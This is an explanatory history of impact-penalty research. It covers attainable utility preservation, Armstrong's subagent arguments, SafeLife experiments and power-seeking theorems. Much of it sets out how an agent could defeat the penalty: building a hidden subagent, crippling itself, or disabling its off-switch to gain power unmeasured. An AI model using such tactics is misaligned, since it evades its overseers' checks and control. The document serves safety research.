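In February 2020, near the end of the sequence, Turner instead gave up protecting the vase. He was now thinking about a superintelligent agent and worried that it would find a way round any auxiliary goal. If the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, the agent could build a machine that watches it and steps in if it ever begins to pursue survival, keeping its chances of survival at their previous level. Its measured ability to survive would not change, however much power it gained for its real goal.

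If the conjecture is right, an agent gains power in order to achieve its own goal. Turner therefore proposed using the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary goal. The agent would pursue $R$ and incur a penalty for becoming better able to pursue $R$. After some further changes, the penalty was

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

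The numerator leaves out the reward for the current step, so that the agent can collect that reward without penalty. It counts only gains, because an agent should not be penalized for holding back from its best plan. The denominator is what the agent would give up by doing nothing for one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from becoming negligible when a very capable agent's prospects hardly change from one step to the next. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

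In the example of the robot with the box, this penalty is the same for the first step of the straight path and for disabling the off-switch. As before, γ is 0.9, the straight path takes two steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes three. The first step of the straight path raises the value of the box reward to 1, while waiting would leave it at 0.9. Waiting reduces the discounted return by 0.09, so the penalty is λ × 0.1/0.09, or 1.11λ. Disabling the off-switch raises the value to 0.9, while waiting would leave it at 0. Waiting reduces the discounted return by 0.81, so the penalty is λ × 0.9/0.81, also 1.11λ. The penalty is λ/γ for any optimal step that gives no immediate reward, provided that doing nothing gives no immediate reward either.

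| Situation | Plan | Total reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No switch-off due | Go straight and break the vase | 0.90 − 1.11λ |
| No switch-off due | Go round | 0.81 − λ |
| Switch-off due | Disable the switch, then go straight | 0.81 − 2.11λ |
| Either | Do nothing | 0 |

If λ is between 0.39 and 0.80, the robot delivers the box and lets people switch it off, which is an improvement over the standard learner. Turner found something similar with the formula in the Correction gridworld, where the agent disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or less. The earlier learning agent had done so for any λ up to 1. But no value of λ makes the robot deliver the box without breaking the vase. Going straight is better than going around whenever either is worth doing, and above 0.81 the robot stands still.

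Krakovna had two general objections to the formula. First, it sets the task reward directly against the penalty, so she expected an agent that either optimised the task as usual or did nothing useful, depending on λ. Second, she thought it could not prevent side effects even in principle. In her virus example, the AI would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but none for causing a pandemic. She also thought that one gridworld was far too little evidence, and she did not want readers to take this version for the state of the art.

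Turner replied that he had designed this version to stop power-seeking, and that a superintelligent agent might learn not to break vases as long as people kept power over it. Shah's objection was harder to answer this way because it concerned the idea itself. He didn't understand how an agent could optimise for something without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner suggested a factory manager whose boss wants plenty of paperclips this month but will fire him if he expands production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, lengthen the working day or switch to a better steel supplier. Turner called these good questions. He later granted that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, though he still felt there might be a better way to express the idea behind them.

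He had also expected the change to stop an agent from building a second, more powerful agent to keep its penalty low, but Armstrong wrote to him describing how the agent could still do so.

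## 2020: how a second agent can defeat the penalty

Armstrong had already raised the problem in a series of posts in early 2020. AUP measures what one agent could achieve. That agent could build a subagent, a second agent that acts on its behalf, which keeps its maker's abilities at the level they would have been at anyway. The subagent can then become very powerful while the penalty stays near zero.

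### The robot in the corridor

Armstrong's first example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), is a robot in a very long corridor. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a blue button at the far end. It can move one square per turn and handle anything in the eight squares around it. Every three squares, the top wall has an alcove containing a glowing square. A robot that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

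A single auxiliary goal guards against this. It gives a large reward, Ω, if the robot ever stands on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. If the nearest glowing square is $k$ moves away, the goal is worth $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$, because the robot needs $k$ moves to reach the square and one more turn to teleport. The table uses Ω = 100 and γ = 0.9 for a robot that starts two moves away.

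| Moves to the nearest glowing square | Attainable utility for the red button | Penalty for moving there from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 7.3 |

The blue button gives a reward of only 1, so the robot always stays exactly two moves from a glowing square. The alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, which lets it zigzag down the corridor at that distance. It completes the task without ever becoming able to teleport, as the designer wanted.

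Armstrong then put the parts for a subagent within the robot's reach.

1. The robot assembles the subagent in a square to one side. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the alcove and teleport, so its attainable utility is 72.9 whether it fits the next part or does nothing. Each step of the assembly has a penalty of 0.
2. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing for ever. With the stepwise baseline, this has a penalty of 0.
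3. The subagent walks to the glowing square, teleports to the blue button and earns the reward. (Armstrong assumed that any robot on the button would do. If the first robot has to be there in person, the subagent can carry it.)

The subagent needs three turns once it is running. If the corridor takes 30 turns to walk and the assembly takes 10, the reward arrives on turn 13 instead of turn 30. With discounting each turn, the reward is then worth about 0.25 instead of 0.04. The penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to build something that can teleport, which is what the designer added the penalty to prevent.

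### What the agent has to be able to do

In a later gridworld, Armstrong had the robot build the subagent without legs, program it, and fit the legs last. The order matters because a nearly finished subagent that the robot could still reprogram might help with an auxiliary goal, which would raise the robot's attainable utility. The program therefore has to be in place early and be hard to change. It also makes the subagent do nothing for its first two turns, so that it cannot get in the robot's way.

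Armstrong's general argument treats the construction as a single action. For each auxiliary goal $R$, the Q-value of building the subagent assumes that the agent will pursue $R$ as well as it can from the next step onwards. The agent can exploit this assumption by giving the subagent the following program: if your maker starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, dismantle yourself, and otherwise work on the task. In every calculation of a Q-value the subagent disappears, so

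$$Q_R(s,\text{build}) = Q_R(s,\varnothing) \quad \text{for every auxiliary goal } R,$$

and the penalty is 0. In reality the agent never pursues an auxiliary goal, so the subagent never dismantles itself. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't make this much harder, because the subagent only has to respond to the one its maker is visibly pursuing.

The argument requires that the subagent can observe the agent's policy and can remove itself or otherwise cancel out its effect on the agent's attainable utility. If construction uses up materials or time, the subagent must make up for the loss. Its ordinary work must also not serve any auxiliary goal better than the agent could have alone. Otherwise the agent's best policy for that goal would be to do nothing and let the subagent work, and the agent's attainable utility would rise.

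Random auxiliary goals make this last condition easy to meet in a large environment. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the subagent leaves the world in a state the agent could not have reached alone. If the agent could have reached $n$ other states, the new state scores higher than all of them under a random goal with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 1,023 reachable states and 30 random goals, the chance that the new state scores highest under at least one goal is about 3%.

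Flo, a contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented on *Appendix* and doubted that the conditions would be so easy to satisfy together. Flo argued that building something that will weaken the agent reduces the agent's ability, so it should carry a penalty unless the damage is reversible. And if the agent can build only one subagent, and a specialist is easier to build than a generalist, then building the generalist makes every auxiliary goal harder to achieve. Armstrong answered that many subagents would trigger the penalty, but a clever agent needs to find only one way of building one that does not. He had no proof that such a way exists in general, and he called the construction stage the part of his argument most open to criticism. He argued that a superintelligent agent would probably find a way, since nobody had shown this to be impossible.

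### Power becomes performance

Doing nothing after building the subagent defeats the penalty only under the stepwise baseline. The inaction baseline always compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, so the subagent's effects still affect the penalty. Armstrong found that under this baseline the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses.

For gains, he used a robot that starts eight moves from a red button it can walk to. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot stands on that button, so the robot's attainable utility for it starts at 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 if γ = 0.9. The blue button is nine turns away by a passage that runs close to the red button, and 28 turns away by a winding passage that never comes within eight moves of it. With a heavy penalty on gains, the robot takes the winding passage, but a subagent can take the short one. When the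 subagent is one move from the red button, its own attainable utility would be 0.9, but the penalty uses its maker's, which is still 0.43 because the maker has not moved. Building the subagent is faster if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

The robot has to give up control for this to work. If the subagent would step onto the red button on the robot's order, the robot's own attainable utility would be 0.9. Armstrong pointed out that the subagent could even be a boulder that the robot had set rolling. Nobody can say what a boulder would achieve if it pursued the red button, so the penalty can't simply include the subagent's abilities.

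The penalty still imposes some restraint. If the short passage ran across the red button, the robot could earn the auxiliary reward by waiting for the subagent to step on the button. The robot's attainable utility would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached, and the penalty would rise too, so the subagent would have to take the longer route. The penalty then limits what actually happens, but no longer limits the subagent's power to press the button.

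A penalty on losses is harder to defeat. In another of Armstrong's worlds, the robot starts 15 moves from the red button and the subagent has no legs, so the robot has to give up its own legs. The robot's attainable utility then falls from 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 to 0, and it incurs a penalty for the difference. It can avoid the penalty if the subagent obeys its orders, but then the pair can still do what the robot could do before.

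The difference between gains and losses follows from two maxima. Let $v(\pi,\pi')$ be how well an auxiliary goal turns out if the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the subagent follows $\pi'$, and let $\sigma(\pi)$ be the subagent's programmed response to $\pi$. Then

$$P_{\text{agent}} = \max_{\pi} v(\pi,\sigma(\pi)) \;\le\; P_{\text{pair}} = \max_{\pi,\pi'} v(\pi,\pi').$$

AUP and relative reachability both measure $P_{\text{agent}}$. Relative reachability still works with the inaction baseline, because keeping $P_{\text{agent}}$ from falling also keeps $P_{\text{pair}}$ from falling below the same level. AUP fails because keeping $P_{\text{agent}}$ from rising does not limit how high $P_{\text{pair}}$ can go. Turner's worry about advanced AI was the power that could be used for the agent's goal, whichever machine used it, and $P_{\text{pair}}$ is closer to that. Armstrong remarked that for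 a low-impact agent it would have been better if the two results had been reversed.

### The version with the agent's own goal

Turner hoped that using the task reward as the auxiliary goal would remove the incentive to build a subagent, because the subagent would have to limit its maker's ability to pursue the task in order to keep the penalty at zero.

Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on the maker's actions. The subagent can cripple its maker so that all the maker's actions lead to the same result, then pursue the task itself.

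He also described how the agent could avoid the penalty on gains while building the subagent. Suppose the agent needs five turns to build a subagent that will finish the task four turns after starting it. The agent programs the subagent to spend one turn restraining the agent if it is ready on turn five, and to start the task immediately if it is ready on turn six. Either way, the subagent finishes the task on turn ten. At each step, continuing construction and pausing for a turn therefore have the same value for the task, so the penalty on gains is 0. The scheme delays the agent by one turn.

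Turner's formula blocks this if building the subagent is exactly the best plan. Pausing would then be just as good, so the penalty's denominator would be 0 and the agent would do nothing under his rule. Armstrong assumed only that building the subagent was close to the best plan, which keeps the denominator above 0.

The change of goal removed the gap between the auxiliary goals and the task, but the agent could still manipulate the comparison with inaction. Turner accepted this as an open problem. He noted that people had often said AUP was doomed by problems that turned out to be fixable, and said he would be surprised if this one proved fatal. Armstrong replied that by the same reasoning he should expect to break the next version too, since he had a long record of breaking impact measures.

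### Rollouts and self-restraint

Krakovna suspected that the problem came more from the baseline than from the use of attainable utility. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, she argued that a fair test of the stepwise baseline should include rollouts, which would capture whatever the subagent does next. An agent could then avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals. To prevent this, the designer could choose an auxiliary goal that any subagent would achieve, such as being in any state other than the one before the subagent was built.

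Armstrong agreed that rollouts prevent the complete escape. From the moment the subagent exists, the rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline. In the corridor, the subagent could no longer press the red button, but it could still learn to teleport.

Armstrong had two doubts about Krakovna's choice of goal. He thought it required a general way to identify subagents, which he believed nobody could provide. She answered that the designer only needs to recognise the starting state. He also doubted that the penalty for building a subagent would always deter the agent. It does so only if it is larger than the penalty for other useful plans, and a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary rewards might keep it smaller. Krakovna accepted that this comparison mattered and added that rollouts can themselves make a subagent attractive. On the winding road, for example,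 they penalise every turn of the wheel, and the agent can avoid these repeated penalties by handing the driving to a subagent.

The rollouts also have to simulate what the agent will actually do. *(In)action rollouts*, another post in the series, considers simulations in which the agent follows a different policy. The subagent can then preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows the simulated policy, and drop nearly all its restrictions once the agent visibly departs from it. If the simulated policy is to do nothing and the agent does nothing, the subagent can't distinguish the simulation from reality and has to keep to its restrictions.

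An agent could separate its measured power from its real power, and Turner called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. One reader suspected that the problem arose because the mathematics treats the agent as separate from its environment, and Turner thought this plausible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related difficulty: an agent that is part of the world it acts on must keep any intelligent subsystems it creates weak, contained or fully aligned with its own goals.

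Armstrong thought that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could defeat any penalty based on what it could do next, even without a subagent. For example, the robot near the red button could disable its own ability to turn while walking. It could then take the short passage, because it would not be able to reach the red button at any point on the way. A reader suggested comparing each action with a random one instead of the no-op, then conceded that the agent could arrange for most of its actions to leave the subagent working on the task.

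### Measures that do not refer to an agent

Words such as "I" are indexical because what they refer to depends on who is speaking. Armstrong called AUP and relative reachability indexical because each is defined by what a particular agent could do. His alternative was a penalty he had developed with Levinstein, which he called "twenty billion questions". It penalizes changes in a vast list of variables, and a change counts equally whether the agent or a subagent causes it.

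| Penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Defeated | Holds |
| Relative reachability | Defeated | Holds |
| AUP | Defeated | Mostly defeated |

The middle column, which leaves out rollouts, is the same for every measure because an agent that does nothing is always at the baseline. The last column shows only whether a subagent weakens the penalty, not whether the penalty is safe. Under twenty billion questions, the agent can build a powerful subagent as long as the listed variables stay close to their baseline values. Armstrong thought that AUP with a rich enough set of auxiliary goals would resemble twenty billion questions, and would probably stop the agent from doing anything. Turner disagreed, and suggested that a large set of goals based on the pixels of the agent's camera would not have this effect.

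Armstrong also defined a penalty on $P_{\text{pair}}$, which would measure the right thing. He could not make it usable, because the designer would have to specify in advance what counts as a subagent.

Another approach puts a requirement on the subagent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five conditions from a 2015 paper by Soares and others on agents that accept correction. One is that any subagents or successors an agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. This would let people stop the subagent in the corridor, but it would not limit how powerful it became before they stopped it.

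Extending the penalty to other agents creates a new problem, because people are agents too. One reader pointed out that a formula altered to catch subagents could give an agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. He compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on the son's age and many other details. He expected that a robust measure for complex environments would have to include such details. Turner thought responsibility was a distraction, and replied that there was already evidence of simple measures working in complex environments.

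## 2019–2020: the test in SafeLife

In December 2019, the non-profit Partnership on AI released SafeLife, a game for testing AI agents, which Turner's group used as its complex environment. Wainwright and Eckersley announced the game in *Introducing SafeLife* (2019) and described the aim as training an agent to do what people want and nothing more. In their accompanying paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they complained that researchers mostly measured safety in small, hand-built environments, where a method can pass just by fitting the test. They called AUP and relative reachability promising, but said both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

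### The Game of Life with an agent in it

SafeLife takes place on a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that walks off the right side reappears on the left. The grid follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead, and at every step its fate depends on its eight neighbours:

- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
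- Every other cell stays as it is.

A two-by-two block of living cells is stable, because each cell has three living neighbours. If the block loses one cell, it grows back on the next step, but if it loses two, the remaining pair dies.

The agent can move in four directions and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so just walking up to a changing pattern can disturb the pattern. Levels may contain walls, crates the agent can push, and spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random.

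In one of the two main tasks, the agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a set of blue squares. In the other, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. In either task, it loses the points if its work is later undone. Green patterns are scattered among the blue squares and red cells but do not affect the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to know whether an agent would leave the green patterns alone without being told to, so they ruled out any training penalty that singles out green cells.

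SafeLife's side-effect score compares the end of an episode with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. A single snapshot would be unreliable because some patterns blink and others change at random, so SafeLife runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds a cell of each colour. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning one set of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell $d$ squares adds $\tanh(d/5)$, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. A cell that has vanished adds 1, so destroying a two-by-two block adds 4.

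The first agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network towards actions that earned more reward than expected. Some had no side-effect penalty, while others lost a fixed amount for every cell that differed from the starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals. The table gives averages over 100 test levels of each kind. Damage is shown as a fraction of the maximum possible, and yellow patterns score about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them, because they change at random.

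| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Damage to green cells | Damage to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Create patterns, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove red cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Remove red cells, no spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Create patterns, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
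| Create patterns, spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Remove red cells, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove red cells, spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without a penalty, the agents became somewhat safer early in training as they stopped acting haphazardly, but getting better at the task after that did not make them any safer. The penalty helped in levels where nothing moved by itself. In levels with spawners, it gave the agent a reason to destroy the yellow cells because they were absent from the starting state. The sushi test was designed to detect this kind of interference. In levels where the agent only had to reach an exit, even a penalty of 0.1 per cell cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to green cells.

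### A single number as the auxiliary goal

A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, while the earlier gridworlds had dozens. Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff could not reuse the gridworld method of giving every state its own random reward, because the agent would have needed an enormous amount of experience to learn the Q-values. Such rewards would also have produced almost no penalty, as in the room with twenty vases.

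A broader goal behaves differently. If a goal pays in proportion to the number of whole vases, breaking the first of twenty lowers its attainable utility by 5%, and so does breaking each of the others. Turner and colleagues obtained a broad goal by having a neural network summarise what the agent saw. The training had three stages:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and stores its observations. These train a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each image to a single number, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from that number.
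2. The encoder's number becomes the reward for the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, another network learns the Q-values for this goal.
3. The researchers freeze those Q-values and train a new policy for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty.

The reward in the last stage is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q_{\text{enc}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{enc}}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

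where $Q_{\text{enc}}$ is the learned Q-value for the encoder's goal. The weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. If it were high from the start, the agent would escape the penalty by doing nothing before it had learned how to do the task. Unlike the gridworld version, the formula does not divide by the value of inaction, so a suitable λ depends on the units in which the encoder happens to produce its number.

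Turner and colleagues described the goal as randomly generated. It was random in that nobody chose it, but the encoder used to define it learned from images of the levels where the agent would later work. The goal therefore carried some information about those levels, though none about which changes people would mind.

No one knows what the number represented, and this could matter a good deal. If the goal rewarded broken vases, for instance, breaking one would hardly change how well the agent could achieve it, because the agent could have broken the vase later anyway. Nothing in an autoencoder's training favors a number that rises with whole vases over one that rises with broken ones.

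### Five training methods on four tasks

The experiments compared AUP with four alternatives:

- PPO, trained on the task reward alone.
- DQN, another standard algorithm, which learns Q-values with a neural network, also trained on the task reward alone.
- AUP with a random projection, which replaces the encoder with a sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, each multiplied by a random weight.
- A state-change penalty, which is close to the one that Wainwright and Eckersley had tried.

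In the task names, "append" means creating patterns in the blue squares and "prune" means removing red cells. Spawners appear in "spawn" levels but not in "still" levels. The append-still levels contain more green cells than the append-still-easy ones. For most tasks, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained each method five times on each set, from different random starting points. They chose their settings on append-still-easy and used them for the other tasks, apart from some changes to the length and order of training.

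| Task | AUP's side effects (PPO = 100%) | AUP's reward | State-change penalty, compared with AUP | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Above PPO's from step 2.8 million | Also few side effects, less reward | Less reward than AUP, side effects like DQN's |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Far fewer side effects, less reward | Like PPO on both |
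| append-still | 63% | Below PPO's and DQN's | Fewer side effects, less reward | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all | Conflicting accounts |

DQN learned slowly on append-still-easy but ended with more reward than AUP. It did very badly on append-spawn. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* contradicts itself about how the random projection did on that task. It groups the method with DQN as doing extremely poorly, but a few sentences later reports that it matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. The discussion section agrees with the better result.

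The state-change penalty beat AUP on side effects in two of the three tasks without spawners. In those levels nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells nearly measures the hidden score. The penalty fails when the environment changes by itself, and it doesn't distinguish between a crate the agent has moved and one it has wedged permanently in a corner.

Append-spawn gives the best evidence for AUP. In that task, the agent with the simple penalty wandered about and earned no reward, while AUP earned more than PPO, did less than half as much damage and took 67% as long to finish. AUP's caution made it slower on append-still, where its episodes averaged about 780 steps, against 472 for PPO. In a post about the paper, Turner could not say why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks like the simpler task.

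The size of the improvement is uncertain, despite the precision of figures like 27.8%. When Turner and colleagues varied the settings on append-still-easy, they reran the default version of AUP on three sets of levels, and it caused just over half of PPO's side effects while earning 98% of PPO's reward. Turner's post also reported a lot of variation between sets of levels. AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO both times, but the reduction ranged from about half to nearly three-quarters, depending on the levels drawn and how the researchers measured it.

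### Why one goal was enough

One of the small gridworlds had needed several random goals, but one was enough in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues again suspected that attainable utilities are correlated across goals, so that destroying a pattern would change the attainable utility of almost any goal. The SafeLife experiments are consistent with this but do not test it directly, which would require measuring how the attainable utilities of many goals change together. The choice of goal seems to matter, because the random projection was just as arbitrary as the encoder's number but reduced side effects only slightly on three of the four tasks.

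More surprisingly, one auxiliary goal did better than four or eight, whereas in the gridworlds extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. Turner and colleagues could not explain the result and hoped that a better understanding of the learned Q-values would help them do so.

The design of the comparison may explain part of it. The encoder produced a single number by default, which the paper's method uses as the auxiliary reward. If the runs with four and eight goals followed this description, they used the same goal four or eight times, with a separately trained network for each copy, and did not test whether several different goals are better than one. Even then, it would be odd that the extra copies made things worse.

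Turner and colleagues also tried encoders that produced 4, 16 or 64 numbers, with a random weighted sum of them as the goal. For most sizes of the set of levels, more numbers meant more side effects. They found that the agent had more trouble learning to pursue these goals, so the Q-values behind the penalty were probably less accurate.

The penalty seemed to help the agent learn its task, which is another puzzle. On append-still-easy, PPO took 2 million steps to reach its final level of reward. AUP spent its first 1.1 million steps training the encoder and the auxiliary Q-values, but it matched PPO by step 2.5 million, after only 1.4 million steps of practice on the task. Its policy network was new when that practice began, so it had no head start.

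Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty might act as a shaping reward, which is extra reward that guides an agent towards good behaviour before it has found the main reward. Designers usually need knowledge of the task to write a shaping reward, but this penalty used none. An agent in SafeLife also loses points when its own patterns fall apart, so a simpler explanation may be that a habit of leaving things alone protects its work. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

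Wainwright and Eckersley had found that their own penalty almost always reduced performance. Turner and colleagues replied that an optimal policy may have to give up some reward to avoid side effects, but that a policy still learning may not have to. Each AUP run took 8 hours on one graphics processor, and each PPO run took 6.

### Actions that the agent can undo

The paper also includes a proposition that extends the limit on penalties for one-step moves to actions that take longer to undo. Suppose the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$ steps, and let $k$ be the larger of the two. Then for every reward function with values between $b$ and $c$,

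$$\big|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\big| \;\le\; \big(1-\gamma^{k}\big)\,\frac{c-b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the agent can always go from $s$ to $s'$. It earns at least $b$ at each of the $k_1$ steps on the way, and then it can do everything that was possible from $s'$, only later. This delay reduces the agent's return most if it could earn the maximum reward $c$ forever from $s'$, and that worst case gives the bound. The same argument works in the other direction.

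In AUP, $s$ is the state after acting and $s'$ is the state after doing nothing. With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, and rewards between 0 and 1, attainable utility can differ between them by at most 1.0 if getting back takes one step, 4.7 if it takes five, and 15.2 if it takes twenty. If there is no way back, the limit is about 33.

The bound holds for every goal in this range, including the correct one that the designers failed to write down. It is therefore also a reason to keep the starting state reachable, as the reversibility penalties of 2018 tried to do. If the agent can return in five steps, the designers have lost at most 4.7 on the correct goal.

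However, the proposition only limits how large a penalty can be. An irreversible action incurs no penalty if the auxiliary goal does not depend on what the agent destroyed. The proposition also requires that the agent can return to exactly the same state. In append-spawn, the task on which AUP did best, spawners add cells at random, so nearly every state is unique and the proposition rarely applies. It also concerns exact optimal values, whereas the SafeLife agents relied on a neural network's estimates.

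### What the results leave open

The main comparison tested agents on the eight levels they had trained on, so an agent could have learned routes around particular green patterns. Turner and colleagues partly addressed this with extra runs on append-still-easy, training agents on 16 levels, on 32, and on a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but for each number even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO. With a new level every episode, an encoder producing 16 numbers reduced side effects considerably without loss of reward. Memorising levels therefore does not explain the whole effect, at least on the task for which the researchers had chosen the settings.

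The designer still has to find a workable λ. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

The penalty also restrains only the trained policy. The agent acts without a penalty for the first 1.1 million steps, and at random for the first 100,000 of these. In a factory, it might break the machines while learning how much they matter to its auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AUP could make expensive mistakes during training, and warned developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

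In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) later tried a different method in SafeLife and tested it on 100 levels outside the training set. They trained one agent purely to avoid side effects, using the game's own step-by-step measure of impact. They then penalised a second agent, which was learning a task, when its action probabilities differed greatly from the first agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could often guide a learner on another without further training.

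Miret and colleagues discussed AUP as a complementary approach but did not run it, so their work does not replicate the AUP results. They also found that policies that did well at the task often caused a lot of damage, while those that caused little damage often achieved little. This makes it less likely that agents in SafeLife can generally avoid damage without doing worse at the task, though a penalty based on attainable utility might behave differently from theirs.

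None of these experiments tested whether AUP stops agents from gaining power, which was the other half of Turner's programme. The score counts disturbed green cells. SafeLife 1.0 has no off-switch for the agent to disable and no other agents to disempower, and Turner and colleagues did not estimate how the agent's POWER changed as it played. A lower score is good evidence that AUP made the agent less destructive, but an agent can gain a great deal of power without disturbing any green cells.

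The SafeLife agents' penalty also gives reason to doubt that they would have accepted being switched off. It compared each action with a single step of inaction, without rollouts, and the gridworld agent that used this comparison had disabled its off-switch. A better auxiliary goal would not have fixed this, because the comparison caused the problem.

Turner had expected AUP to scale, but he had thought it would take more engineering than it did. He thought it might help avoid side effects in real applications if it continued to scale with little overhead, but he remained somewhat pessimistic about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence.

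## 2019–2021: the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Turner posted the first draft of his mathematics of power on 3 December 2019, months before the SafeLife results. He had begun by asking what AUP would do in very small MDPs, because he could not explain why random auxiliary goals worked. He told AXRP that he then realised the same calculations were central to instrumental convergence. A badly specified goal gives a reason to expect somewhat bad results, but it doesn't explain why they should be fatal, and Turner thought power-seeking was a large part of the explanation.

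In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador publicly argued that machines never evolved, so they lack the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. The theorems also answered this argument, because they apply to agents that have no instincts and simply choose whatever earns the most reward. Turner and colleagues published the finished version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, after changing what they claimed and how they proved it.

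### From neutral goals to all goals

The early draft covers only deterministic environments. It also assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, so no state is more likely than another to be rewarding. Turner explained that without this assumption he could not prove much of interest, because someone could tailor a distribution to make any part of an environment look instrumentally convergent.

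One result in the draft applies when every plan worth considering ends in a state where the agent can stay for good. As γ approaches 1, only the reward of that final state matters, and each final state is equally likely to be the best one under a neutral goal. If shutdown is one of 101 such states, it is best for one random goal in 101.

Another theorem connects this probability to POWER, the normalised average of optimal value over many goals. It divides the POWER of the agent's current state into contributions from each branch of the future. With uniform rewards, if one branch contributes 100 times as much as another, taking the first is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal as taking the second.

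This is less informative than it looks. A branch's contribution is the probability that it is best, multiplied by the average reward the agent earns when it is. With uniform rewards, that average lies between 1/2 and 1, so a branch with a large contribution is, more or less by definition, often best. As the draft notes, the contribution also differs from the POWER the agent would have after taking the branch. The draft nevertheless concluded that the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world would be malign.

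In a later draft, with Smith, Shah, Critch and Tadepalli as co-authors, the team allowed for chance and proved some limits. In one small environment, going up and going right are equally likely to be best if rewards are uniform. If high rewards are more common than low ones, so that a reward falls below $x$ with probability $x^2$, going up is best with probability

$$\frac{10+3\gamma-3\gamma^2}{20},$$

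which is about 0.54 when γ is 0.5. Even with neutral goals, then, a map of the environment does not always settle which action more goals favour.

Designers don't choose the reward for each state at random, so neutral goals are also a poor model of the goals they write. The NeurIPS version drops this assumption and covers every reward function, but makes a weaker kind of claim. It sorts reward functions into groups and shows that, in every group, at least as many favour one action as favour the other, without giving a probability that an action is best. Turner and colleagues had also become more careful about the implications, and cautioned that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

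### Visits, swaps and votes

The proof starts from the states a policy visits. Suppose an agent stands in a hallway and can go to shutdown, room A or room B. Wherever it goes, it stays. A policy's visit distribution is a list with one number for each state, which counts the visits to that state and discounts later ones:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

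Here $s_t$ is the agent's state after $t$ steps, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with 1 for that state and 0 for the others. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits after the starting state add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

| Policy | Hallway | Shutdown | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to shutdown | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to room A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go to room B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A policy's value is the sum of the numbers in its list, each multiplied by the reward of the corresponding state. The lists don't depend on the goal, so they describe the agent's options.

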